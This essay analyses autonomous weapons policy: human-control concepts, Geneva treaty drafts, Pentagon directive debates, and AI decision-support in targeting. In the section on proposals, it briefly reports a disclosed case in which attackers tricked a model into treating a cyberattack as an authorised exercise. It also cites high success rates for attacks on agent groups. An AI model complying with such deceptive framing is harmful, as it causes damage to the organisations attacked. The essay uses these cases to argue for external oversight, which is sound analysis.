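Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal still relies partly on definitions and levels. They kept the American test as a necessary condition, so their concerns arise only for weapons that can select and engage targets. They also wrote of higher and lower levels of control, which rank what the person does, whereas the older scales mostly rank what the machine does.

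Critics object that "meaningful human control" merely replaces a vague standard for the machine with a vague standard for the person. Wood (2026) notes that its strongest advocates often don't specify what it would look like in practice. Some versions require a person to supervise every engagement, and Wood calls these "bans in disguise" on weapons that work without supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini had themselves considered the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" an advantage, because governments that disagreed could all use it.

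The objection is a fair criticism of the phrase, but less fair as a criticism of their version of it. A tester can ask whether the patrol aircraft's operator could have stopped a mistaken launch, and an investigator can ask who answers for it. Neither question always has a clear answer. An operator with half a second to object clearly isn't a fail-safe, but one with eight seconds may or may not be, and the three roles don't specify how much time is enough.

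### Limits set before launch

Wood disputes the assumption that control has to continue while the weapon is operating, arguing that a commander who fixes the area, duration and permitted targets before launch has exercised control even if nobody can reach the weapon afterwards. Wood calls a weapon used this way "will-extending", because it carries out what the commander has decided, and contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, which take over the decision.

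The main example is an office thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating to suit. The owner can change the setting only early in the morning. One day, a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous is due to visit, but the owner forgets and wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. Wood argues that the thermostat was under the owner's control throughout, and that the owner failed in a duty by not thinking ahead.

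*Illustration: what limits can do.* Suppose the patrol aircraft's commander unlocks its missiles and sends it out with no radio link. Let *d* be the number of innocent boats per square kilometre, *A* the area, *r* the number of innocent boats that enter each hour, *t* the hours of permission, and *e* the chance that the software takes an innocent boat for a minelayer. The expected number of such errors is

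M = e(dA + rt).

With *e* at 1 in 100 and *d* at 2 boats per 100 square kilometres, a square 10 kilometres on a side that one new boat enters each hour gives, for one hour,

M = 0.01 × (2 + 1) = 0.03.

A square 100 kilometres on a side has ten times the perimeter, so perhaps ten boats enter each hour. Over a full day,

M = 0.01 × (200 + 240) = 4.4.

The aircraft carries only two missiles, so it could make at most two wrongful attacks. The figures are invented, but they support Wood's point that a commander can change the danger enormously before take-off.

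Limits fixed at launch can reflect only what the commander knew then. If the raid that Harpy was meant to protect is called off, or a ferry diverts into the patrol area, someone is still accountable for the result even though no one can prevent it. Wood's argument is therefore strong on accountability but weaker on Amoroso and Tamburrini's fail-safe role. Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, but a treaty has to bind less careful governments too, and such a government could set limits as broad as an entire sea for a month.

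### How the negotiating text changed

In 2023, the treaty's members gave the expert group the new task of formulating by consensus a set of elements for an "instrument", the diplomats' word for an agreement, while leaving open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 that delegates revised over two and a half years. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed how to define the weapons and how to ensure human control among the main disagreements.

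The table shows three successive versions of the description. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reproduced the first. The second comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The legal scholar Aurel Sari discusses the third in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

| Version | How the parts belong together | What the weapon does without human intervention |
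| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | An integrated combination of weapons and technology | Identifies or selects a target, or does both, and engages it |
| December 2025 | A functionally integrated combination | Identifies, selects and engages a target |
| September 2026 | A combination "operating together" | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life |

Replacing "and/or" with "and" narrowed the class. If each of the three functions either does or doesn't happen without a person, there are eight combinations, of which the 2024 wording covers three and the 2025 wording covers one. A Harpoon missile fired at a chosen ship, for example, finds the ship with its own seeker near the end of the flight. It arguably identifies and engages the target by itself, so the 2024 wording might cover it, but the 2025 wording does not because the crew selected the ship.

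The December 2025 draft also specified that a weapon stays in the class even when a person has set its target parameters. Without that sentence, a government could argue that Harpy's crew had intervened by programming it to look for certain radars.

The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may have widened the class again. A weather station that sends wind data to a missile battery may well operate together with it, but the two are not functionally integrated, because the battery can fire without the data. Sari is more concerned about networks in which one sensor finds a target, a second confirms it and any of several weapons attacks. The parts that make up the "weapon system" could then change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might need the legal review that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The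 chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

Because the September 2026 description uses the word "capable", on a literal reading it covers the patrol aircraft, whose software could find and attack a boat unaided. This holds even with the aircraft's missiles locked, whatever the navy intends. The description doesn't cover software that only recommends targets for a person to approve. SIPRI reached that conclusion about an earlier version of the draft, and the September 2026 version still requires that a system be able to engage without human intervention.

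### Bans, conditions and the word "should"

The December 2025 draft drew its line for prohibitions almost exactly where existing law does. It prohibited autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully. It also prohibited using an autonomous weapon when its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances. It contained no general ban on weapons that target people.

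Most of what was new lay in the conditions for using lawful weapons. People had to exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that had displaced "meaningful human control" in the talks, probably, Wood suggests, because some states found the older one too political. The draft listed ways to exercise it:

- restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
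- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person, including through learning in action
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

These measures resemble Wood's limits before launch more than Moyes's control over each attack. A weapon with a self-destruct timer and no radio link could satisfy the third measure. The draft set no maximum area or duration, so a commander could formally comply with very loose limits. It also introduced the measures with "should", whereas the prohibitions were absolute.

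An earlier draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for that wording to be restored. A tester would probably agree, since predictability and traceability are easier to examine than whether a person's judgement suited the context.

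The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The chair presented it the following week and said it contained an agreed description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on testing and accountability, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Delegates immediately disagreed about how much they had accepted. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Turkey said for the record, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

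If Turkey's reading prevails, a navy could send out the unlocked patrol aircraft without a radio link, provided its lawyers judged the mission lawful under existing rules.

### The decision of November 2026

The report went to a conference of all the treaty's members in November. Austria wanted them to begin negotiating a binding protocol and warned that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations and blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the report. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026 against weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law.

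On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. No government has promised to accept the experts' rules as law.

A state can accept a broad description in a voluntary code because it can ignore the parts it dislikes. In a binding treaty, it would have a reason to fight over "capable", "operating together" and every "should", so the agreement reached in September may not last if states decide to write one.

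The experts also inherit the question of weapons that target people. Less than two weeks after the conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) urged governments to return to a specific ban on them.

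## AI that advises, plans and acts, 2023 to 2026

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the description of autonomous weapons that governments accepted in Geneva, because a person still approves each attack. Armed forces have given such software more of the work before a strike. A *decision-support system* sorts information, nominates targets or proposes plans while a person formally decides. An *AI agent* carries out a series of steps towards a goal. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* describes a cycle in which the agent reasons, acts and observes the result. The agent might query a database, run another program, examine the output and change its plan.

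A program that picks out boats and shows them to an officer doesn't meet the select-and-engage test in the American directive, because it never fires. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. If the navy moved the patrol aircraft's nomination software to a server on shore, the software would have as much influence as before on which boats the navy attacked, but the directive might no longer cover it.

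The directive is also harder to apply to a chain of programs. Suppose one program chooses a boat, a second assigns the nearest missile, and the missile flies to the coordinates it receives. No single part both selects and engages the target, so none is an autonomous weapon on its own, but together they do both with nobody intervening. Whether the directive applies depends on whether officials treat the whole chain as one weapon system.

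### One strike, from search to approval

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. An ally supplied the AI model, and the ally's analysts have spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for a legal officer's advice. The commander authorises the strike and it goes well, but nobody has established whether Australian or allied standards applied.

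The article refers to a six-stage targeting cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Much can happen in this cycle before the ninety seconds begin.

Suppose the navy in the strait now has three patrol aircraft, and software in an operations room directs them. There are 400 boats in the strait, and intelligence officers expect a minelaying raid. The figures are invented.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person does | Boats still under consideration |
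| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Sends the aircraft where it expects minelayers | Set the search area that morning | 250 |
| Fix | Locates and classifies each boat, and labels some as minelayers | Chose the cut-off score months ago, during testing | 19 |
| Track | Picks the boats that the three aircraft will follow | Can redirect an aircraft, but the display shows only the tracked boats | 5 |
| Target | Ranks the five, proposes the first and offers three plans for attacking it | Reads the proposal and takes legal advice | 1 |
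| Engage | Sends the order to a missile | Approves or rejects the strike within ninety seconds | 1 |
| Assess | Judges from camera images whether to propose a second missile | Reads the assessment | 1 |

The officer formally decides at the engage stage, after the software has reduced 400 boats to one. At the find stage, the software in effect decided that nobody would examine 150 of the boats. A test engineer chose the cut-off used at the fix stage, so authority moved from the officer to another person. The biggest practical shift comes at the track stage, where fourteen other boats that the software had labelled as minelayers disappear from view because there are too few aircraft to follow them. The three plans at the target stage all attack the same boat, so the officer chooses how to attack but has little say over which boat.

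The officer can veto the strike but, as in the earlier example of 200 boats, can't reconsider the boats the software discarded. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires an attacker who can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. An officer who sees only one boat can't make that comparison, which can have legal consequences.

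The confidence score may not help much. A score of 0.94 could mean that 94 per cent of boats with that score turn out to be minelayers, which would be fairly strong evidence. It could also mean that the classifier labels 94 per cent of boats correctly. If 4 of the 250 boats it examines are minelayers, the share of boats labelled as minelayers that really are minelayers is then

P = (0.94 × 4) / (0.94 × 4 + 0.06 × 246) = 3.76 / 18.52 = 0.20.

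Only about one in five would be a minelayer, although ranking them might improve the odds for the boat at the top.

The Cove article offers draft procedures that units could try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item. Another requires a second officer's approval for strikes above a set level of risk, or for recommendations from an ally's system. These would slow down a careless approval, but a commander could acknowledge "0.94" without learning which of the two meanings it had. The article also proposes that the Australian armed forces publish a standard for each of the 45 combinations of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI, but leaves them to write the standards.

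Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza has led to a dispute over this kind of approval. According to The Cove, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the Israeli military relied heavily on target lists derived from AI. Personnel reportedly approved some recommendations after about twenty seconds. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, meant to aid human analysis, and called the published figures baseless. In both accounts a person formally made each decision, so a definition based on weapon release would not cover Lavender.

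Annett and Giordano, the National Defense University researchers behind the five-level table, made the general argument in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026). They wrote that by the time an AI system submits a particular strike for approval, it is "already far too late", because algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets. They also rejected requiring approval at every intermediate step, because that would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. In the strait, for example, an officer who took ten seconds to review each of the 250 boats examined would need almost 42 minutes.

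### The 2026 dispute over the Pentagon's definitions

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on 24 July by the law and policy site Just Security, Tan (2026) argued that the US should update its existing definitions rather than replace them. The Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

A contract dispute had already made the wording important. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after Anthropic rejected contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons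 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that he had no problem with Anthropic's position but objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knew what the company meant by it. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* raised a similar problem with OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised human responsibility for the use of force, but without the full contract, outsiders could not tell which decisions people would be "in the loop" for.

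Critics of the directive want it to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or loitering munition, even though software that directs many of these weapons may make the important decisions. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one".

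Bondar and Mande report that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. It can take three to six people to carry out a single strike with a small piloted drone, and Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone. Its Delta software combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to handle everything from detecting a target to choosing and using a weapon. Even they use the vocabulary of autonomy loosely, writing first that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems".

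Bondar and Mande's definition would solve the problem of the chain of programs, because software that selects a boat and orders a missile to attack it would count as a weapon system. It would not cover the operations room in the strait, because an officer there approves the strike. They also write that the directive would then apply to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is a much wider class than their definition describes. That class would include the strait software, but it might also include a program that schedules fuel deliveries to the patrol aircraft. Giving scheduling programs the same senior review as missiles would soon leave officials with little time to review either.

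The case for keeping the select-and-engage test is therefore stronger than it first appears. Allies already know the test, and its critics keep it in their wording. But the Pentagon would need a separate rule for software that proposes targets, perhaps a duty to record the targets it rejected and to show officers some of the alternatives. This rule could apply without anyone deciding whether the software is a weapon.

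President Trump had ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 before Tan's article appeared. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive. It also required annual reviews; Annett and Giordano, writing for INSS in 2025, had recommended one every two or three years. The memorandum specified no change to the definitions. It directed the department to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command, and elsewhere defined "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive lacked specific testing protocols for AI.

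The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Some new guidance may be secret, because the White House memorandum also called for a classified annex.

Congress might act separately. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law. It would also spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, including supervision, a way to stop the system, manual control if something fails, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. In the strait, such records could let an investigator learn why the software dropped fourteen suspected minelayers.

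The committee also wants a repository of failures and near misses, which would include cases that accident inquiries never examine. The committee would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to target one. The office that would have to test these systems in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### What the new command has said about delegation

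Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. Vincent (2026) described a 30 November memo setting the command's schedule in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October.

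The approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by building and sustaining affordable uncrewed forces, but it does not specify how much those forces may decide for themselves. The delegation mentioned in the memo is a way to get the command started if Congress fails to pass the necessary legislation, in which case the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The published milestones concern careers, legislation and appointments.

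The Senate committee's draft also proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems that would develop doctrine, according to the Arms Control Association. The command may later have to take up the question, because doctrine for thousands of drones can hardly avoid covering what they may do when their radio links fail.

### What recent proposals adjust and what they fix

Other writers have proposed ways to divide authority between people and AI. *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) sorts these into command autonomy, functional autonomy and the position of a human in the loop. Burak Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point examines the gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises before anyone can intervene. The table compares both with three other proposals.

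| Proposal | What can change | What stays fixed | Support offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annett and Giordano | Level of autonomy, according to mission and risk | Human checkpoints at set thresholds, visible outputs and decision logs | Argument |
| Modern War Institute | Freedom to act, according to what the action might harm | A check outside the AI, and no action without authority | Argument |
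| Visser | Which functions machines perform, and within what limits | A person makes the final decision | Three hypothetical scenarios |
| *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* | Data access and autonomy, according to the type of work | Human approval before any effect on operations or weapons | A design and a plan for evaluating it |
| Hepworth and colleagues | How closely a person controls the machine's actions | The commander's responsibility, authority and accountability | Argument and a fictional scenario |

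None of the five comes with a trial, so the useful comparison is between the problems each could solve if it worked.

Annett and Giordano keep numbered levels but allow them to change during operations. Their scale runs from assistive AI, which gathers data and makes recommendations, to systems that adapt and direct themselves across complex environments. People would be more involved when the risk was high, while urgent operations could use more autonomy with safeguards. Many military decisions are both risky and urgent, such as how to respond to a boat that may be about to lay mines beside a ferry. The model has no rule for whether risk or urgency should prevail in such cases.

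Their later article replaces separate levels with a continuous model. They represent a system's behaviour as *A(f)*, where *f* is frequency. Slow components include the commander's intent and lasting policy limits, and fast ones include reactions to local events. A weighting function *W(f)* strengthens or weakens each component. On the natural reading of their description, the behaviour that results is

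S(f) = W(f) × A(f).

Suppose the patrol aircraft would normally switch its attention to a new boat ten times an hour, and its commander gives such rapid changes a weight of 0.3. The aircraft would then switch three times an hour. This could be a sensible way to stop it from chasing every new contact, but a weight is poorly suited to a prohibition, such as a ban on attacking ferries, because it would make the attacks less frequent without ruling them out. The ban also depends on the target, and *f* measures only how quickly behaviour changes. Annett and Giordano mention "structured constraints", which could contain absolute rules, but they don't explain how to write one into the equation. They define *S(f)* in the text as the system's actual behaviour, but use the same symbol for supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram. In Breaking Defense they propose developing the model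 with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, but they report no results.

Oktenli's proposal handles prohibitions better. Commanders would place the check on an AI's authority outside the AI, at the point where it acts. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for approval and abort if none came. Collecting more sensor data might need no approval, while a strike near protected civilian buildings would always need it.

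To support the external check, Oktenli cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers tricked a capable model into treating the attack as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations. Safeguards inside the model relied on the same false premise. An external check would not have to rely on the model's account of its actions, though it would still need reliable information.

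In the Modern War Institute essay, Oktenli also warns that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, but the proposed remedy only partly addresses this. In the strait, the software shapes the final choice by moving aircraft and pointing sensors, and Oktenli would let it do both freely because each step has low stakes. The rule that a system should stop when it lacks authority is also much safer for attack than for defence. If a ship's gun waits for approval while a missile approaches, the crew may die.

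Visser is more interested in keeping a person at the centre. Under command autonomy, a commander who has lost contact with headquarters uses AI to help interpret information and follow the original intent. Functional autonomy covers what the machines do themselves. In one scenario, two F-35 pilots lose communications and decide to continue a strike, and their missiles then adjust their own approach and aim point. In another, an uncrewed Ghost Bat aircraft recommends a new formation, and the mission commander sets limits before letting it manoeuvre.

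The third scenario resembles the sequence in the strait. A Triton surveillance drone reorders its sensor tasks by itself, a crewed aircraft combines intelligence and tags ships for attention, and a commander then decides whether to recommend a strike. Visser treats this as human decision-making with machine support, but the Triton's reordering has already affected which ships the commander can consider. The software makes no serious mistake in any of the three scenarios, so they illustrate the categories without testing whether people would catch an error. Visser also cites Have Raider, a demonstration in which an aircraft planned and carried out strike missions and reacted to changing threats. The demonstration is evidence of what the software could do, but not of whether the categories help anyone supervise it.

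The Brazilian proposal also describes two types of use between routine logistics work and the tactical use mentioned earlier. A strategic agent may analyse intelligence and develop scenarios, and an operational agent may propose courses of action to a commander. The design includes no autonomous attacks.

These categories are easy to administer because an officer can usually tell which kind of work an agent is doing. They are a less reliable guide to how much the agent influences decisions. If a logistics agent wrongly reports that a frigate has no missiles, a commander may never consider sending the ship, even though the agent only wrote an administrative report. Communication between agents adds another risk. The proposal cites tests in which attacks on groups of agents without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time.

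*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* includes a useful plan for testing a future prototype in a simulated exercise. Evaluators would measure the time saved, compare the agents' recommendations with those of experts, and count how many included a complete trail of evidence. They would also try to manipulate the agents, and record how often people overrode the agents and how long approval took. A low override rate alone would be ambiguous, since it could mean that the advice was good or that officers approved everything. Evaluators could tell which by inserting recommendations they knew to be wrong.

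Hepworth and colleagues object to the idea of "meaningful human control", which they argue assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. They prefer "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. Australian doctrine also separates command from control, treating control as narrower authority over part of what subordinates do.

The change would suit the patrol aircraft when it has no radio link, because nobody can then control its individual actions. But command depends on subordinates who understand what the commander wants. Harpy, for example, would go on searching for radars after its commander had called off the raid it was meant to protect. A machine can respond to that situation only if someone foresaw it or its software can recognise it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, answering "Yes and No" on whether machines can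 meet several principles of mission command. Their concept describes the commander's role well, but an engineer would still need a way to show that the aircraft had understood its orders.

### Measuring autonomy from observed behaviour

Someone watching an unfamiliar drone doesn't know what its designers intended or its commander allowed. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposed estimating the drone's level of autonomy from its actions alone. This could help a force decide how to counter an enemy drone, or reveal that one of its own machines was acting more independently than its designers specified.

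The method compares the machine's actions with a table of human behaviour. An observer records actions such as turning left or right and turns each into a symbol. A computer then calculates the *edit distance* between the human and observed sequences, which is the cost of the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Pittman writes the measure as

L ≡ ε( Σ Hₐ , Σ Oₐ ), with both sums running from t = 0 to T.

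Here *Hₐ* is the set of human actions, *Oₐ* the set of observed actions and *ε* the edit distance. The sums run over the observation period. A greater distance from human behaviour counts as more autonomy. A score below 2 gives level 1 on a five-level scale taken from the car industry, a score from 2 to 2.9 gives level 2, and so on up to level 5. Pittman treats the result as a minimum, because a machine may be able to do more than an observer sees.

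Under Pittman's formula, watching an aircraft for longer can raise its level even if its behaviour doesn't change. Suppose a human pilot's usual circuit is left, straight, right, straight, left, straight. The patrol aircraft flies the same circuit but goes straight instead of making the second left turn. If each edit counts as 1, the distance is 1 and the aircraft is at level 1. After four identical circuits, the distance is 4 and the aircraft is at level 4. Pittman aims for a normalised level, but the formula has no step that normalises it. Dividing by the number of actions would remove the effect of watching for longer, but the score could then never exceed 1, and every machine would be at level 1 unless someone also changed the scale.

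The procedure also ignores any action missing from the human table. If a drone manoeuvred in a way no person could, the observer would leave that manoeuvre out, even though it would be some of the best evidence that a machine was flying the drone. Pittman acknowledges that the method works only for actions with a recorded human equivalent. It also depends on good sensors, and an enemy could deceive it.

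A more basic problem is that behaving unlike a human does not make a system independent of human control. A remote pilot with an odd flying style could score higher than an autopilot that had learned to imitate ordinary pilots. An observer also cannot tell whether a human authorised a strike, because the patrol aircraft would fly the same path and fire the same missile whether an operator had approved the shot or the software had chosen it alone.

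Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical construct and reports no trial of it. Researchers could run a fairly cheap first trial by flying the same drone under remote control, under supervision and by itself, hiding the mode from the observers, and checking whether the scores rank the flights in that order.
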